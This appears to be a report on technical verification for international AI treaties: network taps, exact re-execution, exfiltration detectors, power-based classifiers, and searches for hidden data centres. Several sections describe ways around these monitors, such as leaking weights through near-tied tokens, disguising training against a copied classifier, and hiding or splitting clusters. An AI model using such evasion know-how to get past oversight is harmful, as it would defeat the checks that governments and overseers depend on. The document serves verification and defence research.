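Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot in a monitored data centre. In Cankaya's design, the following happens:

1. The question enters through a cable with a tap on it. The tap hashes the passing data in blocks, without knowing which bytes belong to the question. It does the same with the answer on the way out.
2. The tap sends the hashes, and nothing else, to the verifier. A splitter gives the prover the same signal, so the prover can recompute the hashes from its own recording and confirm that no secrets left with them.
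3. The prover keeps the recording and writes a *manifest*, a list of which hashes belong to which piece of work.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to a sealed evaluation site inside the data centre.
5. The prover supplies the recorded question and answer, the model, and the settings it used. Computers at the site check that the recording matches the hashes.
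6. The computers run the model on the question again and compare the result with the recorded answer. They also check that the work was allowed, for example that the model is on an agreed list.
7. The computers compare their verdicts, and a short result goes to both governments only if they agree. If nothing is wrong, the result might contain only the hashes that the verifier asked about.

The verifier needs to check very little of the traffic. If one record in a thousand is false, the formula for chip inspections gives 3,200 random checks a 96% chance of finding a false one, however many records there are.

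The evaluation site has at least three small clusters, each with different hardware and software. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last. If the verifier's cluster added a stolen secret to its verdict, the verdicts would differ and the site would release nothing. A deliberate failure could still leak one bit, so the prover and verifier would have to agree in advance on how many failures to tolerate.

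A Chinese cluster may still need American AI chips to run a large model at a useful speed. Cankaya proposes putting a small, simple computer in control of them. This computer gives the chips the question but not the recorded answer, and compares their answer with the recorded one itself. A sabotaged chip then would not have the answer it was meant to fake. But the prover also supplies the question and settings, so someone would have to check that it had not hidden the answer in them.

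All of this depends on guards, cameras and inspections, because a prover could bypass the taps with a radio transmitter or a signal in the power lines. Cankaya thinks it is much more realistic to keep such channels below a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, a trillion-parameter model of 2 terabytes would take about 500 years to send out. The evaluation site needs much stricter security, because the verifier's own machines handle the prover's secrets there and leaking even a few bits could matter. But the site might be as small as three racks, which are easier to guard than a whole data centre.

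### Hidden messages in ordinary traffic

A prover could also hide data in traffic that the tap does see. Every packet has a header with some fields that can take almost any value, so a prover could encode data in them. *Fingerprinting* describes a gateway that overwrites these fields with random numbers. If either side chose the numbers alone, it could encode data in them too. Each side therefore commits to a number first, then both reveal their numbers and the gateway combines them. The gateway also holds packets and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the prover cannot send signals through their timing.

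Fake breakdowns are harder to prevent but carry very little information. A cluster of 200,000 chips might have about 96 real hardware failures a day. If each one interrupts an answer of up to 8,000 tokens, the prover can encode about 13 bits by choosing where the answer stops. That adds up to a little over a kilobit a day.

Nobody has yet validated the complete gateway in hardware. A simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, whereas a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Other engineers have built devices that clean packet headers at that speed, so closing the gap looks more like an engineering task than a research problem. The designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. They are more worried about the model's answers, which could carry far more hidden data than all the other channels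 combined.

### Why honest re-runs differ

Re-execution would leave no room for hidden messages if it always reproduced the original output exactly. A language model scores every possible next token. Common software then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a starting value called a *seed*, so a verifier that knows the seed can reproduce them.

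The scores themselves can differ slightly because chips round their results. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 and adds each 4 in turn, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000 both times. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. The order in which an AI chip adds numbers depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many requests it is processing together (the *batch size*). When two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs.

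Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, re-ran 250 honest answers from each of four models. Only 0.4% to 1.75% of the tokens differed, but 41% to 87% of the answers contained at least one differing token. A verifier that treated every difference as cheating would therefore routinely accuse honest provers.

### What tolerant checks can detect

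Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, measured how well a verifier can detect changes despite these differences. For each of three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, they generated about a million tokens in each of nine set-ups. Five set-ups were honest but used different chips or software, and four contained a deliberate change. Their main method, Token-DiFR, compares the total score of the recorded token with that of the token the verifier would have picked. The gap is zero if the tokens match, small if their scores were nearly tied, and large if the recorded token was an unlikely choice. The verifier then averages the gaps over many tokens.

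One of the changes was to store the model's weights in 4 bits each instead of 16, which a prover might do secretly to free up chips for other work. Token-DiFR could tell this model from the declared one within 300 tokens, with a score above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A milder change, which compressed only the model's working memory of the conversation, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. A variant of Token-DiFR that compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations detected the 4-bit weights with two tokens, but the prover has to save those records while the model is running.

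The checks were weaker when the prover and verifier used different hardware. For the 30-billion-parameter model, mixing two types of Nvidia chip hid the smallest changes, such as making the choice of tokens slightly more random. Combining the gaps in other ways restored much of the performance. Karvonen and colleagues also left one honest set-up out of the main results for this model, because its software caused differences about as large as those caused by compressing the working memory. That is reasonable in an experiment, but in a treaty the two governments would have to agree on which software counts as honest.

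None of these changes came from a prover trying to disguise its cheating as rounding. Such a prover could wait until two tokens were nearly tied, then choose one to send a 0 or the other to send a 1. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much data an attacker could smuggle out of a company's servers in this way. For the same 30-billion-parameter model, the paper's detector reduced the hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry. A 1-terabyte model that would take a day to leak without checks would take more than 200 days with the detector.

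This is a big improvement, but the leak grows with the amount of text a data centre produces. *Fingerprinting* converts the result to about 0.1 bits per token. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could then leak 40 megabits per second, enough to extract a 1-terabyte model in less than three days. This assumes that every chip is working at full capacity and the attacker controls every answer. A thief who has broken into some of a company's servers would struggle to meet these conditions, but a prover that owns the data centre might.

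### Exact re-execution

The leak would disappear if the verifier could reproduce the rounding too. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that it usually can. When Cankaya repeated the same work on Nvidia chips, standard software gave results identical to the last bit, provided it ran with the same type of chip, weights, software version, batch size and division of the model among chips. The exceptions were some models with weights compressed to whole numbers, because their software let parallel parts of the chip add to a total in whatever order they finished, which varies from run to run.

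Of the five, only the batch size normally changes while a model is in use, so the prover has to record only one extra number per step. The verifier does not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of several types of Nvidia chip. In a test on one part of a 4-billion-parameter model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly.

The checks should also take little computing power. Re-running 3,200 6,000-token exchanges on a model with 100 billion active parameters takes about 3.8 × 10^18 operations. One of the chips in the earlier 32,000-chip example could do this in under three hours. Cankaya estimates that imitating the rounding on ordinary processors would take at least 30 of them a full day, which is still very little for a large data centre.

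Exact results can also reveal some kinds of hidden work. If a prover slips an undeclared request into a batch, the batch size changes, which may change the rounding of the declared answers. In Cankaya's tests, however, neighbouring batch sizes sometimes gave identical results, and batch size stopped mattering when the model read in texts longer than about 4,000 tokens. Some newer software is designed to give the same result for every batch size, which makes re-execution easier but removes this clue. A treaty might therefore have to specify software whose rounding reveals the batch size.

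### Training is harder

All of these experiments tested inference. Training adds the backward pass, which Cankaya did not test. Some common software for this step adds numbers in an unpredictable order. The Chinese developer DeepSeek uses alternatives with a fixed order, partly because repeatable runs are easier to keep stable. Re-running training exactly is therefore plausible but unproven at large scale.

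The amount of data is another problem. For inference, the monitored perimeter can be as small as a few hundred chips, because the traffic that matters is mostly text. A training run on 32,000 chips needs a perimeter around the whole cluster, or taps on the much faster cables inside it. To re-run part of the training, the verifier also needs commitments to the checkpoints, as in Shavit's scheme, but a tap at the edge would not capture checkpoints that stay in the building. Cankaya's system overview suggests tapping the internal cables but recording only random samples. Engineers are still testing whether optical splitters work reliably at the speed of these cables.

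A run spread over several data centres would be even harder to verify, because a lot of data has to pass between buildings and the links are difficult to secure. Cankaya expects future clusters to be large enough to make such runs unnecessary. In a discussion of the draft, Cankaya recommends starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until methods for training are ready. A treaty that capped training would then depend on those audits, which have all the problems of evaluations. However, taps could already help confirm that the chips a government has declared for inference are running approved models.

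### Wiping the memory

Even if no large file can leave the building, a prover could learn something from secret work inside it. A model takes up terabytes, but the answer to "which of these two training methods works better?" is a single bit. No tap can block every message that small, so enforcing a limit on AI research would require checking what the chips do between declared jobs.

A secret training run has to store its weights between steps, so a verifier could erase all memory at random intervals and let the prover reload only approved models. To check that nothing else remains, the verifier fills the memory with random data, which can't be compressed, and then requests pieces from random positions. If the prover has kept a 2-terabyte model on a rack with 100 terabytes of memory, it has no room for 2% of the random data. About 230 requests would give the verifier a 99% chance of asking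 for at least one missing piece.

The prover could store the missing pieces on another machine and fetch them when asked, so the verifier also sets a time limit. A server reads its own memory in 0.07 to 0.2 microseconds, while fetching data from a neighbouring server takes one or two microseconds. Cankaya knew of no demonstration that a device on the network can reliably measure this difference. The verifier could instead disconnect the machines from one another during the test.

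The procedure also interrupts work. Cankaya estimates that wiping the fast memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and wiping the servers' built-in drives would take hours. In an early test by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, wiping one rack reportedly took about 24 hours and still left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Keeping permanent storage out of the monitored racks would probably solve much of this problem, but the servers would then have to load every model over the network.

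### Proofs instead of re-runs

With zero-knowledge proofs, the two sides would not need an evaluation site, because the verifier's machines would never handle the prover's data. The usual objection is that the proofs take too much computation. A 2024 system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens correctly, whereas the same chip can process them in about half a second.

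Karvonen and colleagues call such proofs impractical, citing an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days. That estimate assumes a separate proof for each token, whereas Cankaya's system overview assumes a single proof for the whole answer. One proof should be enough, because a model can check all the tokens of a finished text in one pass. The prover also only has to prove the few answers that the verifier picks. At 803 seconds each, 3,200 proofs would occupy 30 A100s for a day.

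Cankaya calculates that, for a fleet of 200,000 chips, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. Each proof for a model a hundred times larger might take ten times as much computation, but this extrapolates from a trend in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The newer system by Liang and colleagues needed about a sixth of zkLLM's time for a model of the same size. This suggests that proofs are getting faster, although the newer system proved only the main operations and the two tests are not directly comparable.

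The computation needed for proofs is therefore a smaller obstacle than it first appears. But proof systems calculate with whole numbers, so their results differ slightly from those of an AI chip, and the verifier would again have to tolerate small differences. Proving every rounding step is an unsolved problem. Most proof systems also reveal the model's architecture, which a company may want to keep secret. Re-execution currently takes much less computation and is further along, but it requires the two sides to agree on a sealed site. The commitments stay valid, so a verifier that starts with re-execution could still demand proofs about old traffic once the technology improves, if the prover keeps its recordings.

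### A pilot on one rack

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* announces a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, but gives no measurements. Karvonen and colleagues already tested DiFR on H200s, so the pilot can add evidence about whether the whole process works, from the tap to the re-run, and how often it fails on its own.

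A test on one rack will not show how well the system works during a large training run or against a hostile owner. Amodo also describes a test site run by Lucid Computing, a start-up, which may provide more evidence about hostile owners. A government-funded team there tries to defeat verification devices attached to servers with H100 chips. The team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes.

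### Malfunction or cheating

A check that is accurate for one token can still produce too many false alarms when a verifier applies it to millions. Rinberg and colleagues give their detector's false-alarm rate as 0.01% in one place and as less than 1% in another. If the lower figure applies to each token, 3,200 answers of 600 tokens would produce about 190 false alarms, and a rate of 1% would produce 19,200. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues raised the alarm at the first token that this detector classed as dangerous, nearly every honest series of 250 answers set it off.

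The paper's own method adds up weak evidence over many answers, like a gambler betting that the prover is cheating. The gambler starts with one unit of money, gains when an answer contains a more suspicious mismatch than honest answers usually do, and otherwise loses a little. An alarm goes off if the money reaches 200 units. If the prover is honest, the odds are never in the gambler's favour, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.5%, however long the monitoring continues. Allowing for errors in measuring how often honest answers contain such mismatches raises that limit to 1%.

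In tests, this method never flagged an honest server. It caught attackers who did not know the seed after a median of 6 to 14 answers. Attackers who knew the seed could choose the closest ties and were much harder to catch. The method always caught them on one 32-billion-parameter model when they sent 0.026 bits per token, but never on a 30-billion-parameter model with more natural variation, even at 0.030 bits. That rate would let the 200,000-chip cluster leak a terabyte in about eight days. A treaty prover runs its own servers and would normally know the seed, so this attack is the main concern. Series longer than 250 answers might reveal it, but not if the mismatches stay within the range the verifier has accepted as honest.

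The verifier measures that range in test runs with the same model, software and kind of questions, and has to measure it again when any of these changes. A prover that wants room to cheat therefore has a reason to choose software with a lot of natural variation.

With exact re-execution, a single mismatch shows that something went wrong but doesn't identify the cause. Cankaya's system overview distinguishes three cases. If the prover cannot produce a recording that matches its hash, it has failed the check outright. If the re-run gives a different answer, the prover may have recorded the wrong settings, a machine may have malfunctioned, or the work may not have been what the prover claimed. If the clusters at the evaluation site disagree, one of them may be faulty or compromised. The last two cases require an investigation.

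The rounding may help investigators detect hidden requests. Suppose the prover reported a batch of 32 requests, but investigators can reproduce the answer only by assuming 33. The discrepancy could be a bookkeeping error or a hidden request, and one case would not show which. If the same discrepancy kept appearing at night, a bookkeeping error would be hard to believe.

Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn what its ordinary faults look like. The two governments would also agree on a series of steps, each revealing more to the investigators, that reliably determines whether a fault was an error or malicious. Cankaya leaves the details open because they are partly political. One reader of the draft objected that a cheater could stay within the normal rate of faults while the verifier, used to false alarms, learned to ignore anomalies. The reader argued that the rate of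 false alarms limits what any investigation can establish. This objection is strongest where the verifier has to judge what a model was used for, since such judgements will often be wrong.

A low rate of unexplained faults may not matter much for a cap on training. If the verifier tolerates one bad record in a thousand, and every record represents the same amount of work, the owner of 32,000 chips can hide the work of 32, which would need almost 250 years to perform 10^26 operations. The verifier could tolerate far fewer faults under a limit on automated research, because those 32 chips could run about 32 AI systems doing research.

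## Telling training from inference in a known data centre

Some proposed treaties would restrict training but not inference, so that companies could keep selling access to the models they already have. The simplest such rule would let a data centre run models but not train them. Network taps and re-runs could help check compliance, but they require the owner's recordings and a sealed evaluation site. Verification would be much easier if the verifier could tell training from inference with a meter on the power cables.

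### How training differs from inference

In a large training run, the chips calculate, exchange results and update the weights in a regular cycle, typically about once a second. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a steadier power supply for AI servers, reports that an H100's power drops by about 80% during this exchange. The power draw of a job on 50,000 chips might therefore swing between 35 and 7 megawatts. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) instead describes the exchange as a brief spike in power, but a detector that looks for a regular rhythm should work in either case.

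Inference usually has no such rhythm. A chatbot's servers take on new questions and finish old ones at every step, so their power draw varies irregularly. Reading a long question also loads a chip differently from writing the answer, because arithmetic speed limits the first and memory speed limits the second.

Training and inference also differ in memory use. To answer questions, a model with a trillion parameters needs about 2 terabytes for its weights, plus working memory for each conversation. Training it with common methods takes around 16 terabytes, because the chips also store the calculated changes and running averages that guide the next update.

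Traffic between chips may be the clearest sign of whether a data centre is training a model or running inference, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that it stays on the internal network, where an outside observer cannot see it.

### Accuracy when nobody is cheating

A *classifier* is a program that learns to sort things into categories from labelled examples. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built one that uses nine readings Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They took these readings once a second during 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine types of chip. The classifier consists of 400 decision trees that vote on whether a chip is training.

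The classifier's overall accuracy is 98.2% across the whole collection, in which 30% of the runs were disguised training. A better figure for cooperative owners is 97.6%, its average accuracy on undisguised kinds of work that were left out of its training data. It also worked well on new hardware, with more than 99% accuracy on each type of chip when trained only on data from the other eight.

The classifier wrongly flagged 3.1% of the 30-second periods that contained no training. If a verifier monitored a chip all day, that would mean about 88 false alarms even if the chip did only inference. The verifier would have to combine many readings before accusing anyone.

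The owner's software also reports the readings, and could replay yesterday's readings from inference while the chip trains a model. Rahman and Tajdari assume that future hardware will prevent this. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) avoids the problem by using a probe clamped around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The most recognisable part of training was the weight update, which shows up as a brief dip in power while the chip waits for its memory.

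### Accuracy against disguises

Rahman and Tajdari then took turns improving the disguises and the classifier for five rounds. The original classifier caught as few as 6% of runs with some of the first disguises. After learning from a range of disguises, it caught an average of 95.2% of runs that used a new one. It did best on training spread over several chips, catching at least 99.6%, though these tests used at most eight chips.

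In the last round, the owner had a copy of the classifier. In one disguise, the owner ran training only while the copy put the chance of training below 30%, and switched to other work whenever the estimate rose. Such disguises hid up to 94% of the training. Retraining the classifier on some of them raised detection of the others to between 43% and 87%. Rahman and Tajdari call this access a disaster scenario, but a treaty verifier should probably expect it. A government would want to inspect any software that monitors its data centres, and an intelligence service might steal the software even if inspection were refused.

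Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises:

- splitting the weight update into small pieces
- slowing the chip down
- mixing training with decoy inference
- mixing decoy inference with LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights

When they trained their classifier on three of these, it detected at least 99% of recordings of the fourth, unless the fourth was diluted LoRA. It detected between 48% and 88% of diluted LoRA recordings, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looks for the dip during a weight update raised this to at least 98%. However, they designed the rule specifically to catch diluted LoRA, so the improvement is little evidence of how the detector would handle a new trick. Every recording of training also contained at least one complete update. An owner who updated the weights less often could leave many five-second recordings without one.

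The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. That would be a serious handicap for a company racing its competitors, but a government that wanted one secret model might accept it.

### One meter for the whole site

Putting a probe on each of 32,000 chips would be a lot of work, so a verifier might prefer a single meter where the power enters the building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that looks for the rhythm of training and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. The meter needs only two readings a second. In simulations, the detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods, or about three a day.

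Only one of the eight tested ways of hiding the rhythm worked well. It greatly varied how much work the chips did between updates, which hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. By adding up weak evidence over a full day, the detector still caught 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. The disguise did not slow the chips down, but it made training less efficient. In a test on a very small model, training took 93% more computation to get the same result.

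The main weakness is that all the power data were simulated. For training, Kimpson and colleagues adapted a model from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), which draws on published measurements. They wrote their own model of inference and have not checked it against a real data centre. Some ordinary inference, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight, is also rhythmic and could set off the detector.

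Electrical engineers are also working to remove the rhythm, because large power swings can damage the grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that fills the gaps in training with meaningless calculations. On a real cluster, it removed the visible pulses and slowed training by less than 3%, a much smaller penalty than that of the disguises above. A faint rhythm might survive, since the detector still found simulated runs whose owners had filled the gaps in a similar way, but the engineers did not test whether a sensitive detector could find one.

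Batteries or other energy storage could flatten the load completely. Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting the meter between the storage and the chips. But the *EasyRider* design smooths the load inside each rack, so the verifier would need a meter in every rack.

### Comparing the work with the declaration

All these detectors look for signs of training, so a cheat can try to remove the signs. Scher and Thiergart proposed instead recording what the permitted work looks like and flagging anything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 running a small model of 168 million parameters. The detector learned only from recordings of the chip reading questions, writing answers and sitting idle. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among periods of inference, typically within three seconds.

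It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for more than eight of those hours. The test included only about 28 minutes of answering questions, which is too little to estimate how often a busy commercial service would set off the alarm.

This method depends on accurate recordings of the permitted work. If inspectors forget to record one kind of permitted work, they will normally notice, because the alarm will go off whenever the chip does it. It is much worse if the owner secretly trains a model during the recording session. The detector sets its alarm level from about 28 minutes of permitted work, and adding 90 seconds of training to those recordings was enough to make it miss the best-hidden run. The added training caused no extra false alarms that might have warned the inspectors. Kimpson recommends supervising the recordings and regularly testing the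 detector with training that resembles what a cheat might hide.

A company that serves dozens of models would also have to declare every kind of work and let inspectors record it, probably again whenever its software changed. An alarm would show only that the chip had done something undeclared. In Kimpson's tests, harmless scientific calculations looked as suspicious as training.

### How much computation a meter can miss

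The verifier could also ignore the rhythm and estimate the amount of computation from the total energy used. This is difficult because the energy per operation varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that an operation on an Nvidia A100 used between 0.8 and 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on the number format. Even within one 16-bit format, the energy varied by a factor of two depending on which numbers were multiplied. An owner can therefore do the declared work with numbers that take less energy to multiply and use the saved energy for hidden work.

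In one test, they hid operations equal to 41% of the chip's full capacity without using more energy than an honest run would. They calculated that the true limit could be as high as 116%. It can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work. If the verifier could re-run the declared work, observe the chip's clock speed, and rule out the kinds of hidden computation that use the least energy, the limit would fall to 5.9%. But no method of observing the clock speed is ready for use against an owner who might cheat.

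Even 5.9% of a large cluster's computation could exceed the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Over 90 days, 32,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second each could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations, and 5.9% of that is 1.5 × 10^25. This assumes that a result from one A100 would hold for a whole cluster of newer chips, which Kimpson and colleagues do not claim.

### Reinforcement learning blurs the line

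Gargiulo and Kulp's experiments and Kimpson's used ordinary fine-tuning, in which nearly all the work is recognisable as training. Reinforcement learning is different because the model also has to generate attempts at a task, which is inference.

The share of inference depends on how the developer trains. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, so generation accounts for only a quarter of the operations if the developer uses every attempt once. But chips are less efficient at generating text. At the utilisation rates in the earlier examples, 10% for generation and 40% for training, generation would take up 57% of the chips' time. If the developer trains on only the best tenth of the attempts, this rises to 93%.

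The power draw of such a run would look a lot like that of training diluted with decoy inference. The decoys in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment wasted computing power, which was a large part of the disguise's overhead. In reinforcement learning, the inference is useful, so much of the disguise adds no overhead.

A developer could also generate attempts and update the weights in different places. In the last example, about 29,800 of the 32,000 chips would generate attempts, and the other 2,200 would update the weights. The larger group could sit in a data centre that is only allowed to run models, and a perfect classifier would correctly classify the work there as inference. The verifier would have to find the smaller group or notice that the larger one kept loading new weights.

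A better rule might therefore refer to the weights instead of the type of work. The site could be allowed to run only models on an agreed list, with a limit on how often the owner could add a new one. A verifier could re-run samples to check which model was in use. The limit would make reinforcement learning much slower, because the developer could not keep sending updated weights to the chips that generate the attempts. However, the developer could still use an approved model to write training data for a different model elsewhere. A ban on that would have to cover how people use a model's answers outside the data centre, which no meter can measure.

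### What a threshold is worth after a few years

A cap on training computation avoids some of these problems, because it can count generation and weight updates together. But as algorithms improve, a given capability takes less computation to reach. A common estimate is that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. The table shows the effect on a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, assuming chips stay the same speed. The last column assumes random inspections of an owner with a million chips, as in Shavit's scheme.

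| Years from now | FLOP for the same capability | Chips for a 90-day run | Inspections for a 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 71 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 650 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 400 | 5,800 |

The rate is uncertain, and progress on one kind of task may not carry over to another. The requirement would drop by a factor of ten in a little over three years if it halved every year, and in less than a year and a half if it fell fivefold a year.

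One response is to keep lowering the threshold. The treaty could schedule the cuts in advance so that governments would not have to negotiate each one, but the schedule would be too strict or too loose if algorithms improved at a different rate than expected. Each cut would also bring more universities and small companies under the rule, and the table shows how quickly inspections would become harder.

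Another response is to restrict the research that produces better algorithms. This addresses the cause, but limiting AI research has the difficulties described earlier.

A fixed threshold would still have some value, because it would stop developers from combining better algorithms with much larger training runs. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a developer that stayed at 10^26 FLOP for two years could then train a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10^26 FLOP today. If it could also use ten times as much computation, it could match a model that takes 9 × 10^27 FLOP today. A fixed threshold would therefore slow the most advanced developers, but it would not keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach for long.

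A ban on training at a site has no threshold to update, but it has a similar problem. If a verifier can miss 1.5 × 10^25 operations today, the same number of operations would be enough in two years to train a model that now takes about 1.3 × 10^26.

### Starting with public clusters

Most of the experiments used few chips, and the study of whole data centres used simulations. A proposal from September 2026 would address this by having publicly funded computing centres publish measurements of their own AI work. These centres can provide data from large clusters and label what each chip was doing. Commercial developers also have large clusters but are unlikely to reveal that information, and independent researchers can label their work but have few chips. The proposal suggests starting with Alps, a Swiss supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, where researchers developed Apertus,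 a language model with public weights and training data.

The centres would first publish the readings that their chips already produce, labelled as training, inference or other work. They could later add power probes and network taps. This plan follows the example of Galmon, a network that lets anyone monitor Europe's Galileo navigation satellites independently of their operator. Volunteers built Galmon within about two months of a failure of the satellites in 2019.

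Researchers could use such an archive to test whether classifiers that work on eight chips also work on thousands, and how often they raise false alarms over weeks of normal use. They could also use it to replace some of the simulated data behind the site-wide detector. Creating the archive seems well worth doing because it requires no treaty and little new hardware. It would be most useful if it included reinforcement learning and a busy inference service, which a research cluster may not have.

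It would not show whether a classifier can detect cheating. Galileo's operator was not trying to fool the volunteers, whereas the owner of a data centre controls the software that reports the readings and can change the work itself. The centres that volunteered would also be the ones that nobody suspects, and a company could join to look cooperative while avoiding stricter checks. A government that wanted to hide training could also use the open data to practise. The centres could invite outside teams to hide training runs on their clusters, then publish how many went undetected.

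## Finding chips and data centres that nobody declared

A government that wants to train a prohibited model can do so outside its declared data centres, on chips the verifier does not know about. Taps and power meters cannot detect this training because nobody has installed them there. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of verification to fail as training takes less computation. Monitoring known chips and tracking new ones from the factory also get more expensive, but in both cases the verifier starts with a chip it knows exists.

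*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to look for secret training or undeclared data centres, and a way to evade each. Five need no permission from the suspected state: satellite and aerial images, electricity data, customs records, financial records and whistleblowers. Wasil and colleagues call these *national technical means*, the arms-control term for a state's own ways of watching another from outside. Three more are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers.

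The other two rely on chips that report where they are or how people use them. According to IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, checks designed for exported chips could also help monitor future AI agreements. But many chips already in use lack the necessary features, and the owner of a hidden chip can keep it offline.

### How visible 45 megawatts is

The 32,000 chips in the earlier example could do a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. They draw about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, or 45 megawatts in total. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, and the cooling equipment makes a data centre identifiable in satellite images.

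According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the cooling equipment a site needs depends on how many chips it holds. A site with 10,000 H100s produces about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. It may cover only 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have such equipment. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

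They rate three physical methods at four sizes, measured in H100s or their equivalent in computing power:

| Method | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Aircraft and drones | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails |
| Electricity data | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails |
| Any of these, if the owner hides the site | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |

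The ratings for satellites rest largely on one test, in which Joshua Clymer's data centre classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are not much evidence, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may do better. Aircraft can see more detail than satellites, but a state can keep them out of its airspace.

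Electricity data are of limited use on their own because many other businesses use a lot of power day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with an average capacity of 75 megawatts, so a steady load of 45 megawatts would not stand out among them. The verifier also needs records from the local power company, which a hostile government could withhold or falsify. Electricity data are most useful in combination with images. For example, a warehouse that has a huge electricity bill but no visible cooling is worth inspecting.

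A satellite should therefore find a single 45-megawatt site if its owner has not tried to hide it. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an owner could hide a data centre by building it underground, pumping its heat into a large body of water, or putting it inside a power plant. An owner can also generate its own electricity. Vibration sensors might detect an underground site, but someone has to place them nearby, so they are only useful for checking a location that is already under suspicion.

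Koopmanschap and Barten's online summary, *Is a pause enforceable*, is more optimistic than their paper. According to the summary, a pause appears enforceable as long as a prohibited run needs more than about 10,000 H100s. A reader replied by quoting the paper's concession that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites with even 100,000 H100s. The objection is fair, because the 10,000 figure holds only if the owner isn't hiding anything.

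### Splitting the chips over 20 sites

If the owner spreads the 32,000 chips over 20 sites, each site has 1,600 chips and draws about 2.2 megawatts, well below the 10 megawatts at which satellite detection becomes reliable. Even five sites of 9 megawatts would fall below that threshold. According to the figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, the world has between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres of 1 megawatt or more. Many other buildings look similar from above.

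Inspectors could not visit every building that might hide an undeclared data centre. Suppose a country has 10,000 such buildings, and 20 of them contain one. Inspectors choosing at random would need about 1,150 visits for a 90% chance of finding at least one. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed 18 inspections a year.

Splitting also carries a risk for the owner, because the verifier needs to find only one site. If each of the 20 sites has an independent 10% chance of discovery, the verifier has an 88% chance of finding at least one. If each has a 1% chance, the verifier's chance falls to 18%. The chances will not be fully independent if all the sites use the same disguise.

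An owner with more time may not need to split the chips. The 8,000 chips that could finish the same run in a year draw only 11 megawatts, which is close to the level where satellite detection becomes unreliable. Better algorithms would reduce the number of chips needed.

### Training across distant sites

Splitting the chips only helps if the sites can train one model together. Until recently, slow links made this impractical, because conventional training requires the sites to exchange weight updates after every step. Over a link of 10 gigabits per second, sending the 2 terabytes of updates for a trillion-parameter model takes about 27 minutes. If the computation for each step takes ten seconds, the chips would be idle more than 99% of the time.

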